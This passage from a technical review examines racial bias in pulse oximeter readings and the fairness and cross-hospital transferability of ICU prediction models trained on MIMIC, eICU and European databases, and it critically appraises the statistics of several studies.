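At readings of 93–96%, which most clinicians would find reassuring, Black patients were 68% more likely than White patients to have hidden hypoxaemia. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites a similar gap in another intensive-care study. In that study of 26,603 patients, Henry and colleagues found hidden hypoxaemia in 3.6% of White patients, 6.2% of Black patients, and 6.6% of Asian and American Indian patients.

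Patients with hidden hypoxaemia also did worse afterwards. Wong and colleagues measured organ failure with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which adds up points for six organ systems. Scores were similar at the time of the blood test, but 24 hours later they averaged 7.2 in patients with hidden hypoxaemia and 6.3 in the others. Hidden hypoxaemia remained associated with death after adjustment for age, sex and SOFA score, although the unadjusted difference in mortality was statistically significant only among Black and White patients.

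These findings do not show that the misleading readings caused the harm. Severe illness can make an oximeter inaccurate, for instance by reducing blood flow to the fingers. Patients with hidden hypoxaemia had higher lactate before the blood gas test, which suggests that they were sicker in ways that the SOFA score missed. Wong and colleagues consider it plausible both that misleading readings lead to harm and that severe illness causes misleading readings.

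Skin colour is also unlikely to explain the whole difference between racial groups. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) describes the views of an expert panel that met in 2022. The panel accepted that oximeters perform differently in patients with dark skin, but thought that other factors, including poor blood flow, explained some of the difference. Researchers can rarely separate these causes using hospital records, because the records list race but not skin colour. The data Wong and colleagues used also lacked the oximeter's brand and signal quality.

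The records also cover only patients whose doctors ordered a blood gas test. Doctors ordered one in 5.6% of encounters with White patients, 3.4% with Asian patients, 2.8% with Black patients and 1.9% with Hispanic patients. Wong and colleagues suspect that hidden hypoxaemia went undetected more often in the groups with fewer tests. The records could also overstate how common it is in Black patients, if doctors tested them only when especially worried.

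### How a model can be unfair without being given race

Suppose a mortality model receives the oximeter reading but not the patient's race. If a Black patient and a White patient both have a reading of 95% and match on every other input, the model must give them the same risk. But the Black patient is more likely to be short of oxygen. If most of the training patients were White, the risk the model learns for a reading of 95% will mainly reflect White patients.

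Removing race from the inputs cannot solve this, because the error is in the reading itself and remains even if the model cannot infer a patient's race. Wong and colleagues did not test whether race can be predicted from readings, but their counts allow a rough estimate. Using the three ranges in the table to predict that patients with higher readings are Black rather than White gives an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Even that small signal may partly reflect which hospitals the patients attended. Race might be easier to predict from a long series of readings, and models can recover it from chest X-rays, as discussed later. But a check for whether race can be predicted from single readings would find almost nothing here, even though the accuracy of those readings differs by race.

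### Two models that differ only in the oxygen measurement

Martins, Matos and colleagues trained pairs of models to test whether the error affects predictions (*Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning under Counterfactual Thinking*, 2024). The models in each pair were identical except for one input. One received the oximeter reading, and the other received the arterial saturation from a blood gas test, which represents a world in which oximeters have no bias.

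This design requires patients with both measurements. The researchers used BOLD, the blood-gas and oximetry linked dataset, which combines patients from MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU. It matches blood gas values with oximeter readings taken within five minutes and keeps only pairs in which both values are between 70% and 100%. The original dataset has one pair per hospital stay, but Martins and colleagues extended it to all available pairs, for a total of 163,396 pairs from 34,252 patients.

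| Patients | Number | Hidden hypoxaemia | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25,979 | 2.8% | 17.4% |
| Black | 3,397 | 3.8% | 17.3% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1,448 | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Asian | 605 | 2.5% | 19.0% |
| Other or unknown | 2,823 | 2.5% | 17.7% |

Hidden hypoxaemia is less common here than in Wong and colleagues' data, perhaps because BOLD leaves out arterial values below 70%.

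At the time of each pair, the models predicted three outcomes (actual rates across pairs in parentheses): death in hospital (24.0%), a respiratory SOFA score of at least 1 in the next 24 hours (41.6%), and a rise of at least two points in the overall SOFA score (23.8%). Patients who died tended to have more blood gas tests, so they account for a larger share of pairs than of patients and have extra weight in the results.

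The other inputs were age, sex, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and SOFA scores. Race was not an input. The researchers tested logistic regression and XGBoost with ten-fold cross-validation, keeping each patient's data in a single fold. XGBoost generally did better, so they report its results in detail.

### Where the oximeter made a difference

Besides AUROC, the researchers measured accuracy (the share of predictions that were correct), recall (the share of bad outcomes that the model flagged) and the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged cases that had a bad outcome. They compared the models by race and by how far the oximeter reading differed from the arterial value.

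| Patients | Oximeter model compared with blood-gas model |
|---|---|
| All | Usually slightly lower AUROC, with marginal differences |
| Black | No statistically significant difference |
| Asian | Worse across tasks; for example, F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.51 |
| Oximeter at least 3 points too high | Lower recall, higher accuracy; recall for death fell from 0.63 to 0.59 |
| Oximeter too low | Higher recall, lower accuracy |
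| Hidden hypoxaemia | Lower recall, higher accuracy |

The loss of sensitivity was clearest in patients whose oximeter overestimated saturation by at least three points. Of every 100 paired readings from patients in this group who later died, the oximeter model flagged 59 and the blood-gas model flagged 63, a statistically significant difference (P < 0.001). The pattern was similar in the other two tasks. An overestimate makes a patient look healthier, so the model is more likely to miss a bad outcome. It also raises fewer false alarms, so accuracy can still rise because most patients do not have the outcome.

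This is good evidence that the models use the saturation value, since nothing else differed between them. But grouping patients by the gap between the two measurements partly determines the result. When the oximeter reads well above the blood gas value, the blood-gas model receives the lower saturation, so it will tend to assign these patients a higher risk and flag more deaths, even if both measurements are equally accurate. The opposite result in patients whose oximeter read too low fits this explanation.

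Comparing whole racial groups avoids the problem, but gives only weak evidence of harm. Predictions for Black patients were not significantly worse, although these patients had the most hidden hypoxaemia and Martins and colleagues had expected a difference. The result for Asian patients comes from only 605 people, about 60 in each test set. With so many comparisons of groups, tasks and measures, a few would also look significant by chance.

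A simple calculation shows why an effect by race could be too small to detect. Suppose the oximeter reads at least three points too high for 40% of the Black patients who die and 30% of the White patients who die. A loss of four points of recall in those patients would lower overall recall by 1.6 points for Black patients and 1.2 points for White patients, a difference of only 0.4 points. (The 40% and 30% are invented.)

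Other inputs probably also made up for some of the oximeter's error. Both models received the respiratory SOFA score, which normally uses the oxygen pressure from a blood gas test, so even the oximeter model had some separate information about oxygen. A model that relied more heavily on the oximeter might lose more performance from the error. The study also includes only patients who had a blood gas test, and hidden hypoxaemia may matter most in patients who weren't tested because their oximeter reading was reassuring.

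Martins's master's thesis, *A Data-Driven Framework for the Assessment and Mitigation of Clinical Measurement Disparities* (2024), repeated the design with thermometers. Earlier research had found that forehead infrared thermometers were less likely than oral ones to detect fever in Black patients, but not in White patients. In the thesis, the results for Black and White patients went in opposite directions but were not statistically significant. The evidence for a similar bias in thermometers is therefore much weaker than for oximeters.

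### Why a race-based correction fails

Subtracting each racial group's average error from its oximeter readings would remove the difference in average error between groups, but not the difference in how widely the errors vary. Patwari and colleagues tested this correction on about 218,000 pairs of oximeter and blood gas values from eICU. On average, the oximeter read 1.58 points too high for White patients and 2.60 points too high for Black patients. The errors were also more spread out for Black patients, with errors of more than 10 points in 8.1% of their pairs, compared with 4.9% for White patients.

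In a hypothetical example, an oximeter reads 2 points too high for everyone in group A, while in group B it is correct for half the patients and reads 4 points too high for the other half. Both groups have an average error of 2 points. Subtracting 2 points from every reading corrects group A but leaves half of group B's readings 2 points too low and the other half 2 points too high.

The same problem appears when staff use an oximeter as an alarm for hypoxaemia. Raising the alarm threshold for Black patients has the same effect as lowering their readings. The table shows how often the alarm would detect true hypoxaemia and how often it would go off for patients without hypoxaemia.

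| Patients and alarm threshold | Hypoxaemia detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| White, below 88.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black, below 88.5% | 22% | 2.8% |
| Black, below 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

Raising the threshold by two points almost closes the gap in detection, but it creates a larger gap in false alarms. Patwari and colleagues found no pair of thresholds that made both rates equal for Black and White patients. For Asian patients, a correction of about one point would give roughly the same results as for White patients, though the data were limited.

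Some of the extra spread probably comes from weaker light signals, and some from the racial categories themselves. People whom US hospitals record as Black have a wide range of skin tones, so a single correction will be too large for some and too small for others. It is also unclear which correction would suit a patient whose parents are of different races. Giving a prediction model both race and the oximeter reading has the same limitation, because the model could learn a different average risk for each group at a given reading but could not recover the precision that the reading lacks. In the thesis, Martins tried three other ways of reducing the bias, which narrowed some disparities but did not help overall.

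### What happened to ventilation decisions

Doctors use oximeter readings too, so the error can affect the treatments that a model learns to predict. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) estimated the error's effect on invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. They studied 37,222 eICU stays and 4,897 MIMIC-IV stays that lasted at least a day and had at least one matched pair of oxygen measurements.

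Black and White patients may receive different treatment for many reasons, so the researchers tried to isolate one causal path, from race through oxygen measurements to ventilation. They sorted the data into background *z* (age, sex and existing illness), other clinical measurements *w* (such as lactate and temperature), and oxygen measurements *v* (the oximeter reading, the arterial value and the gap between them). They then compared the expected outcome *Y* if patients were Black with the expected outcome if the same patients had the oxygen measurements typical of White patients. The second quantity is

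Σ E[*Y* | Black, *w*, *v*, *z*] · P(*v* | White, *w*, *z*) · P(*w* | Black, *z*) · P(*z*),

where the sum runs over all values of *w*, *v* and *z*. The oxygen measurements follow the pattern in White patients, while everything else follows the pattern in Black patients. Subtracting this from the first expected outcome gives the *path-specific effect*.

| Effect through oxygen measurements, Black compared with White patients | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
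|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated | −0.21 points | −0.46 points |
| Length of first ventilation | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |

The effect on whether patients were ventilated was tiny, at two to five fewer per 1,000, possibly because doctors look at much more than the oximeter before making such a serious decision. The effect on duration was larger, especially in Boston. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the other clinical measurements, as some earlier work had done. Leaving them out could exaggerate the apparent effect of oximeter error and sometimes reversed its direction, so differences in patients' condition can easily be mistaken for device bias.

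These estimates depend on strong assumptions. The oxygen measurements include the true arterial value, so the estimated effect would include any real difference in patients' lungs as well as the device's error. The method also fails if an unmeasured factor influences both the oxygen measurements and the other clinical measurements. Poor circulation seems a likely candidate, because it can raise lactate and disturb an oximeter.

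The reported 95% intervals are also surprisingly narrow. The 7.4-hour estimate in MIMIC-IV has an interval of 6.9 to 7.9 hours, from a cohort of fewer than 5,000 stays. If the intervals describe the average over the study's 500 random resamples rather than the spread between them, the real uncertainty is much greater. The analysis also used only oxygen measurements from before ventilation began, so it cannot show whether later misleading readings delayed the removal of the breathing tube. Zhang and colleagues say the Boston result needs further investigation.

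### What US regulators require

The FDA's guidance on testing oximeters dates from 2013. According to Wong and colleagues, it asks for a test group in which at least 15% of people have diverse skin pigmentation, including two with dark skin. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft replacement with much more demanding recommendations:

- At least 150 healthy adults should take part, providing 3,000 or more pairs of oximeter and blood values.
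- Researchers should assess skin colour directly, using both a ten-level chart and an instrument, and at least a quarter of participants should come from each of three skin-tone groups.
- The typical error across all participants (the square root of the average squared error) should be below 3 points.
- The average error should differ between skin-tone groups by less than 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.

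Using skin tone instead of race avoids one weakness of a race-based correction. But the limits on differences between groups apply only to the average error. An oximeter could meet those limits and still give more scattered readings for people with dark skin, the problem Patwari and colleagues identified. Tests on healthy volunteers also cannot show how a device performs in intensive-care patients with poor circulation.

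The draft is not in force; the FDA labels it "Not for implementation" on its website. Even the final version would be a recommendation that manufacturers could meet in other ways. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the oximeter document as "under construction", outside both priority lists. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it had become a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027.

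The FDA expects that some oximeters already on sale could meet the new criteria without major changes, and it plans to review updated labels for them within 30 days. Better oximeters would help patients directly, but they would not correct the readings already stored in MIMIC and eICU. Using a model trained on those readings at a hospital with the new devices would also introduce a dataset shift, because a given reading would no longer have the same error.

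## A mortality benchmark tested by race, insurance and hospital

The oximeter studies started from a known measurement error and looked for its effect on predictions. A fairness audit usually starts by comparing a finished model's performance across groups of patients, then looks for the cause of any differences.

*Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) audited one of the most widely reused models in the field, which Harutyunyan and colleagues had published in 2019 as part of a public benchmark on MIMIC-III. Several dozen research teams had since used the benchmark to compare their own methods, without checking how the model performed for different groups.

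### The model and the Stanford patients

The model uses data from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. It is an LSTM that processes each input separately before combining them. The 17 inputs are mostly vital signs and coma-scale scores, along with glucose, blood pH, inspired oxygen, height and weight. They do not include race, sex, insurance or age.

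Röösli and colleagues rebuilt the MIMIC-III cohort of 18,094 Boston patients and assembled a second cohort of 6,066 patients treated at Stanford between 2014 and 2019. They tested the Boston model on held-out Boston patients, then on the Stanford cohort without retraining it. They then retrained it on Stanford data and tested it on other Stanford patients.

The two hospitals' records had different gaps. Blood pressure was available for an average of 43 of the 48 hours in Boston but only 20 at Stanford. Coma-scale scores were missing entirely from about 1% of Boston stays and 14% of Stanford stays, while height was missing from 81% of stays in Boston and 10% at Stanford.

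| | Boston model in Boston | Boston model at Stanford | Stanford model at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate in test data | 11.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.499 | 0.408 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Deaths flagged (recall) | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Flagged patients who died | 61.8% | 65.8% | 78.3% |

The Boston model's AUROC fell by 0.034 at Stanford, about the average fall in the external validations reviewed earlier. It was also 0.045 lower than the retrained model's AUROC, and this gap is a better estimate of what the hospital would lose by using the Boston model. Differences in charting may explain part of this loss, but the researchers did not test that.

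The model's accuracy rose at Stanford, although it ranked patients by risk less well. Most patients survive, so predicting survival for everyone would have been 89.8% accurate there, barely below the model's own accuracy. When one outcome is much more common than the other, a problem called *class imbalance*, high accuracy is little evidence that a model predicts well.

Röösli and colleagues also blame class imbalance for the model's low recall, but the recall is low partly because of the threshold. The model flagged only one death in four or five. The benchmark flags a patient only when the predicted risk reaches 50%, and few patients are that likely to die. If 100 patients each had a true risk of 40%, a perfectly calibrated model would flag none of them, and about 40 would die. A lower threshold would catch more deaths but also cause more false alarms.

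Calibration was worse at Stanford, where the Boston model predicted an average mortality risk of 7.0% but 10.2% of patients died. In Boston, it predicted 10.4% and 11.6% died. Retraining helped only a little, and the retrained model underestimated risk in high-risk patients more than the Boston model did. The move between hospitals therefore cannot be the only reason for the poor calibration.

### Unequal performance by race and insurance

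The researchers compared AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve between groups. They drew conclusions only from gaps that differences in death rates between the groups could not easily explain.

| Comparison | Boston model in Boston | Boston model at Stanford | Stanford model at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients | Worse for Black patients | Much worse for Black patients | Much worse for Black patients |
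| Medicaid and private insurance | Worse for Medicaid | Little difference | Worse for Medicaid |
| Women and men | Little difference | Little difference | Somewhat better for women |

The gap between Black and White patients appeared in all three tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the two Stanford tests share patients, so there are only two independent samples, and the Stanford one is small. It includes 354 stays by Black patients, about 33 of which ended in death. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 measured on that many deaths and survivors has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.09.

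The retrained model's test set was even smaller, with 354 stays. Black patients in it had a death rate of 7.3%, so even if they accounted for a fifth of the stays, there would be only about five deaths among them, and the margin of error would be about 0.24. The larger gap after retraining is therefore weak evidence that retraining made the model less fair.

These results don't show that the model relied on a shortcut. Röösli and colleagues did not try to predict race from the 17 inputs, or change an input to see how the model's predictions changed. A correlation specific to Boston should also matter less once the model is retrained at Stanford, but the gap did not shrink. If the gap is real, its cause probably exists at both hospitals.

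The study does not identify the cause of the disparity. A shortage of Black patients in the training data does not explain it well. The Boston data had 2,016 stays by Black patients and only 679 by Hispanic patients, yet at Stanford the Boston model performed slightly better for Hispanic patients than for White ones. Oximeter error could contribute, because oxygen saturation is one of the inputs, though its measured effects on other models were small.

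The Medicaid result is harder to interpret. The Boston model performed worse for Medicaid patients on Boston data but showed no meaningful gap on Stanford data, where the model trained at Stanford did show one. Each model may have learned local patterns that suited privately insured patients better. The difference could also be chance, since the Stanford data include only about 100 deaths among Medicaid patients, most of them presumably outside the final test set.

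The main problem for patients on Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65 and some people with disabilities, was calibration. Both models underestimated risk more for these patients than for the other insurance groups. The simple explanation is that the models do not receive the patient's age. In the Boston cohort, the death rate rose from 5.6% among patients under 30 to 21.8% among those aged 90 or over. A 40-year-old and an 85-year-old with the same vital signs get the same predicted risk, which tends to be too low for the older patient.

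Medicare patients at Stanford also had more chronic illness than other patients with the same predicted risk, by about one point on the Charlson index, a weighted count of existing diseases. The model receives neither age nor diagnoses. Leaving out inputs such as age probably made the predictions less fair to older patients, even though it may look fair.

### Ten hospitals and four regions

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used eICU to measure how much such gaps vary between hospitals. They trained logistic regression models to predict death in hospital at each of the ten hospitals with the most stays, then tested every model at every hospital. The 14 inputs, taken from the first 24 hours, were 12 physiological measurements, age and whether the stay was for planned surgery. Each hospital contributed the same number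 of stays, 1,631.

Across all pairs, the median AUROC was 0.801, and the median change from the training hospital was a fall of 0.018. The middle half of the changes ranged from a fall of 0.065 to a rise of 0.032, so many models did better away from home. Calibration suffered more. The median *calibration slope* was 0.853, where 1 is ideal and a lower value means that predicted risks are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for the others. (It is the *b* that Pike's recalibration estimated.)

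Results depended heavily on the hospital. Hospital 73 had the most patients but an unusually low death rate. When models trained there were tested at other hospitals, their AUROC fell by a median of 0.087.

Singh and colleagues then pooled hospitals into four US regions and trained a model on 5,000 stays from each. Transfer was much better between regions than between hospitals, with a median AUROC of 0.804, a median loss of 0.001 and a calibration slope of 0.968. The regional models had three times as much data as the hospital models, so this improvement cannot be attributed to the mix of hospitals alone.

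To compare results by race, the researchers put African American, Hispanic and Asian patients in one group and everyone else in another. They flagged patients whose predicted risk exceeded the test hospital's death rate and measured the share of deaths that the model missed in each group. The median gap between the groups was 9.3 percentage points for models transferred between hospitals and 4.0 points for models transferred between regions. Some models missed a larger share of deaths in the minority group, and others in the majority group.

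Singh and colleagues conclude that models can be unfair even when their average performance is good, and that pooling did not solve the problem. But the gaps are measured without regard to which group fares worse, so chance alone will produce a positive number. Suppose a test hospital has 20 deaths in the minority group and 80 in the majority, and a model would miss 30% of deaths in both groups in the long run. The measured gap would exceed about 8 points half the time. With 5,000 patients instead of 1,631, that threshold would drop to a little over 4 points. Both figures are close to the gaps the study observed.

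The death counts in this calculation are invented, and the real counts vary a lot. At hospital 338 the minority group had only 74 patients, of whom perhaps three to seven died. Some hospitals may well have real disparities, but the medians are not good evidence of their size.

The regional results have a similar problem. When models were moved from the Midwest to the West, the rate of missed deaths was 6.4 points higher for the minority group, with a 95% interval from −7.7 to 17.4. The reported significance test puts this gap clearly above zero, but it treats 100 overlapping samples of the same patients as separate evidence.

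### What the causal analysis adds

Singh and colleagues also asked which variables differ between hospitals. In a statistical test, the overall distribution of the data differed between every pair of hospitals. To trace the differences to particular variables, they used Fast Causal Inference. This method first links every variable to every other, then removes a link if the two variables become independent when certain others are held constant. The remaining links may reflect a direct influence or an unrecorded shared cause.

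The hospital had direct links to age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory tests. The other measurements varied between hospitals only through these variables. Race had direct links to four vital signs, four laboratory tests and planned surgery. Four of these nine inputs also had direct links to the hospital. The researchers infer that the relation between race and clinical measurements varies between hospitals, and that this could explain why a model's disparities vary too.

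The analysis narrows the search, but it describes the data, not the models. The study did not test whether removing any one of the four inputs would shrink a disparity. A link between race and blood pressure could also come from differences in illness, care or device readings, and the graph does not distinguish between these causes. The overall difference between two hospitals' data correlated only weakly with the loss in performance, so large differences in the data are often harmless to a model.

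### Models that travelled well

Hospital 73 also appears in the 2018 study by Johnson and colleagues, this time as a test site for a model trained elsewhere. That model, trained on half of 46 eICU hospitals, had an AUROC of 0.849 there. Models trained only on hospital 73's own patients had an AUROC of 0.614 with 200 patients and 0.796 with 2,400, still well below the imported model. Two other hospitals showed a similar pattern.

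A model trained at hospital 73 tended to transfer badly, while a model trained at many other hospitals worked better there than a local one. A hospital that distrusts imported models and builds its own from a few thousand patients may end up with a worse model. The imported model had far more training data, about half of 50,106 stays, and Johnson and colleagues did not separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of using many hospitals. Pike's reverse test kept the number of patients constant, but it examined only the effect of timing inputs. Johnson and colleagues also did not report results by race, although race was one of the model's 82 inputs.

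A model from a single hospital can also transfer well. In *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019) developed an early-warning system from 36,098 admissions to an intensive-care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Every five minutes, the system estimates a patient's risk of circulatory failure in the next eight hours. They defined circulatory failure as lactate of at least 2 mmol/L with either low blood pressure or drugs to support the circulation.

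A compact version with 17 variables had an AUROC of 0.939 in Bern, compared with 0.940 for the full version. Its performance fell only slightly when the researchers applied it unchanged to MIMIC-III. Retraining it on MIMIC-III helped only a little, and the retrained model was worse at settings that catch most events. MIMIC-III provided less training data than Bern and had blood pressure readings about once an hour instead of every two minutes.

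The outcome probably helps explain the good transfer. Circulatory failure is defined by lactate, blood pressure and supporting drugs, and the model receives all three. A simple decision tree given only their latest values had an AUROC of 0.883 in Bern. A patient whose blood pressure is already close to the limit is likely to cross it in any hospital. The compact model also used how often staff took measurements, so it may still have learned some local habits. But Hyland and colleagues removed whole categories of inputs and found that they carried overlapping information, so good performance probably did not depend on measurement frequency alone.

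In actual use in Boston, more of the alarms would be false than the reported precision suggests. Positive time points were less common there (1.8%, against 3.1% in Bern), and the researchers adjusted the reported precision to the Bern rate.

The Bern system also did worse for some patients in its own hospital, for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. It caught 76.6% of events in neurological patients and 91.2% in the others. Doctors often aim for higher blood pressure in patients with brain injuries, and local damage can raise these patients' lactate. They can therefore meet the study's definition of circulatory failure without having it, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

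### Four databases from three countries

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, made a broader comparison. They converted 334,812 stays from an Amsterdam hospital, the Bern hospital, eICU and MIMIC-IV to a common format, then trained neural networks to predict three outcomes: death in intensive care (from the first 24 hours of data), acute kidney injury within the next six hours, and sepsis within the next six hours. The 52 inputs were vital signs, laboratory results and basic patient details, with indicators for missing values.

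The table gives AUROC for one of the three types of network they tried. The second column shows the model trained on the database it was tested on. The next two show the worst and best models trained on one of the other databases, and the last shows a model trained on all three others together.

| Task and test database | Own model | Worst outside model | Best outside model | Other three combined |
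|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death: Amsterdam | 0.839 | 0.753 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| Death: Bern | 0.859 | 0.746 | 0.808 | 0.785 |
| Death: eICU | 0.856 | 0.730 | 0.821 | 0.828 |
| Death: Boston | 0.869 | 0.756 | 0.848 | 0.839 |
| Kidney injury: Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.704 | 0.884 | 0.856 |
| Kidney injury: Bern | 0.826 | 0.645 | 0.709 | 0.683 |
| Kidney injury: eICU | 0.875 | 0.640 | 0.842 | 0.804 |
| Kidney injury: Boston | 0.876 | 0.641 | 0.848 | 0.835 |
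| Sepsis: Amsterdam | 0.753 | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.742 |
| Sepsis: Bern | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.722 | 0.746 |
| Sepsis: eICU | 0.741 | 0.597 | 0.697 | 0.711 |
| Sepsis: Boston | 0.816 | 0.657 | 0.764 | 0.787 |

In every row, the model trained on the local database did best, though the Boston model almost matched it for kidney injury in Amsterdam. Scores varied greatly with the choice of outside model. For kidney injury in eICU, the Boston model scored 0.842 and the Bern model 0.640.

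Models trained on the other three databases combined beat the best model trained on a single outside database in all four sepsis tests and in none of the kidney tests. Results for predicting death were mixed. A hospital rarely knows in advance which outside model would suit it best, so a combined model that comes close to the best one is still useful. Rockenschaub and colleagues also found that the combined models often overestimated risk, which is unsurprising because the death rate ranged from 5.5% in eICU to 15.8% in Amsterdam.

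Models trained on the American databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV, transferred best for predicting death and kidney injury. The eICU models may have benefited from data covering many hospitals, but the MIMIC-IV models did about as well with data from only one. Both databases are much larger than the European ones. For the mortality task, eICU contributed 113,382 stays and MIMIC-IV 52,045, compared with 12,859 from Bern and 10,535 from Amsterdam. The number of patients may therefore matter as much as the number of hospitals.

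Kidney injury models transferred poorly to and from Bern. No outside model scored above 0.709 there, and the Bern model scored at most 0.704 elsewhere. Like circulatory failure, kidney injury is defined by measurements (creatinine and urine output), so a physiological definition does not guarantee good transfer. The Bern database records the rate of urine output directly, whereas the researchers had to calculate it for the other databases, which may have changed what counted as kidney injury. The sepsis labels also differed, because Bern and eICU had no usable data on cultures.

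The table also shows why a model's score on outside data can mislead without a local model's score for comparison. The eICU sepsis model appeared to transfer well, scoring 0.741 on eICU data and 0.764 on Boston data, but a model trained on the Boston data scored 0.816 there. The eICU model therefore missed much of the predictive information in the Boston data.

Rockenschaub and colleagues tested five training methods designed to favour relations that hold in every training database. None was consistently better than ordinary training on the combined data. One method raised the AUROC for kidney injury in Bern from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it in eICU from 0.804 to 0.656. With only three training databases, it is hard to distinguish a stable relation from a coincidence.

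If a hospital has some data of its own, it can adapt an outside model. *Evaluating Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Models in ICUs Under Distribution Shift* (2025) compared ways of doing this across Bern, MIMIC-IV and eICU. Fine-tuning, the usual approach, did consistently worse than the main alternatives. Retraining or merging the datasets worked best with fewer than 8,000 or more than 32,000 local stays. Between those sizes, a method that penalises differences in how the network represents patients from the two sites did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.720 compared with 0.719 for retraining and 0.712 for merging.

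Published scores can make single-hospital models look better than they are. The 2026 meta-analysis *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems* found a higher pooled AUROC in single-centre studies of intensive-care death than in multicentre ones. The single-centre studies often tested their models on patients from the same hospital, which is an easier test.

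### Adding another hospital's data to help one group

Better average performance at a new hospital does not guarantee better performance for every group in it. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested whether extra data could improve a model's performance for a particular racial group. For each of the 12 eICU hospitals with more than 2,000 stays, they trained a baseline model on 1,000 patients. They then added 1,000 patients from the same hospital or another one and measured the change in accuracy on 400 test patients.

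The effects varied by group and by hospital. At hospital 458, data from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but lowered it for patients recorded as "other". At hospital 420, added data helped White patients but sometimes made predictions much worse for Black patients, even when the extra patients came from hospital 420 itself. More data from the same hospital usually helped, though some other hospital's data often helped more. (Added X-ray datasets can also make a model worse, as discussed later.)

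Small groups make these results uncertain. Black patients make up about 5% of hospital 420's stays, or roughly 18 of 400 test patients, so one changed prediction would shift the group's accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. Tan and colleagues averaged over five splits of the data, which reduces the noise but does not remove it.

They then looked for a rule that would identify helpful data in advance. Choosing hospitals with a larger share of the target group, or with more patients from it, did not reliably help. Nor did it help to choose hospitals whose patients from that group most resembled those at the target hospital. These failures matter because the strategies are the obvious ones, but a modest benefit could be hard to detect in such small groups.

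The *mean discrepancy* did track accuracy. It is the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. If 10 of 100 patients have the outcome and the model flags 4, the discrepancy is 6 percentage points. At least 6 predictions must then be wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 94%. In general, accuracy is at most 1 minus the discrepancy. Added data tended to help minority groups when it reduced this discrepancy.

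Some of that relation follows from arithmetic. A model can have no discrepancy and still flag entirely the wrong patients. To use the rule, a hospital would need outcome data for enough patients in the group it wants to help, and it often lacks that data.

The researchers also tried recalibrating the models after adding data. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added hospital.

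| Group | Added hospital | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Best | +4.2 | +3.4 |
| Black | Median | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Black | Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | Best | +6.1 | +8.7 |
| Other | Median | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Other | Worst | −3.4 | −13.0 |
| White | Best | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| White | Median | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| White | Worst | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing good data matters more than recalibration and that combining the two generally works best. The table supports this clearly only for White patients, who gained from recalibration in all three rows. For Black and "other" patients, recalibration made the worst case worse, probably because the researchers estimated the correction from 200 patients with the same mix as the training data, and at most of these hospitals most patients were White.

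The best and worst cases also exaggerate the effect of choosing a hospital. The researchers picked them using the test results, and among a dozen noisy results, one will look good and another bad even if the added data make no difference. For Black patients without recalibration, the best and worst changes are nearly equal and opposite, and the median is close to zero.

In a second experiment, researchers used MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital, treating elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate sources. Performance again improved for some groups and worsened for others, but this evidence is weaker. The inputs included diagnosis codes, which can leak the outcome. The largest loss came when the researchers added emergency patients to the training data, and accuracy for Black patients with urgent admissions fell by 4.2 points. The urgent group included only 17 Black patients,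 so the fall amounts to less than one patient.

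## Traces of race in clinical notes

The Boston mortality benchmark used 17 measurements and no demographic details. It is harder to keep race from a model that reads clinical notes, because notes can reveal a patient's race without mentioning it. Notes on Black and White patients may differ because the patients have different diagnoses, because staff examine or treat them differently, or because staff describe similar patients in different words. Diagnoses are useful medical information, but a model that learns from differences in care or wording may repeat the habits of the staff who wrote the notes.

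### Predicting race after removing the words for it

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested how much information about a patient's race remains in clinical notes after explicit mentions of race are removed. They used nurses' notes for 28,032 MIMIC-III patients and 29,807 patients at Columbia University Medical Center in New York, all of whom had reported their race as Black or White.

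To find the terms, they trained a model to predict race from the words in the notes and read through its most predictive words. They then deleted "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White" from the notes. The Columbia notes still contained identifying details, so they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that pointed to race.

New models trained on the remaining text reached an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. The table groups some of the most predictive words by the probable source of the difference.

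| Probable source | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | sickle, asthma, hypertension | hypothyroidism |
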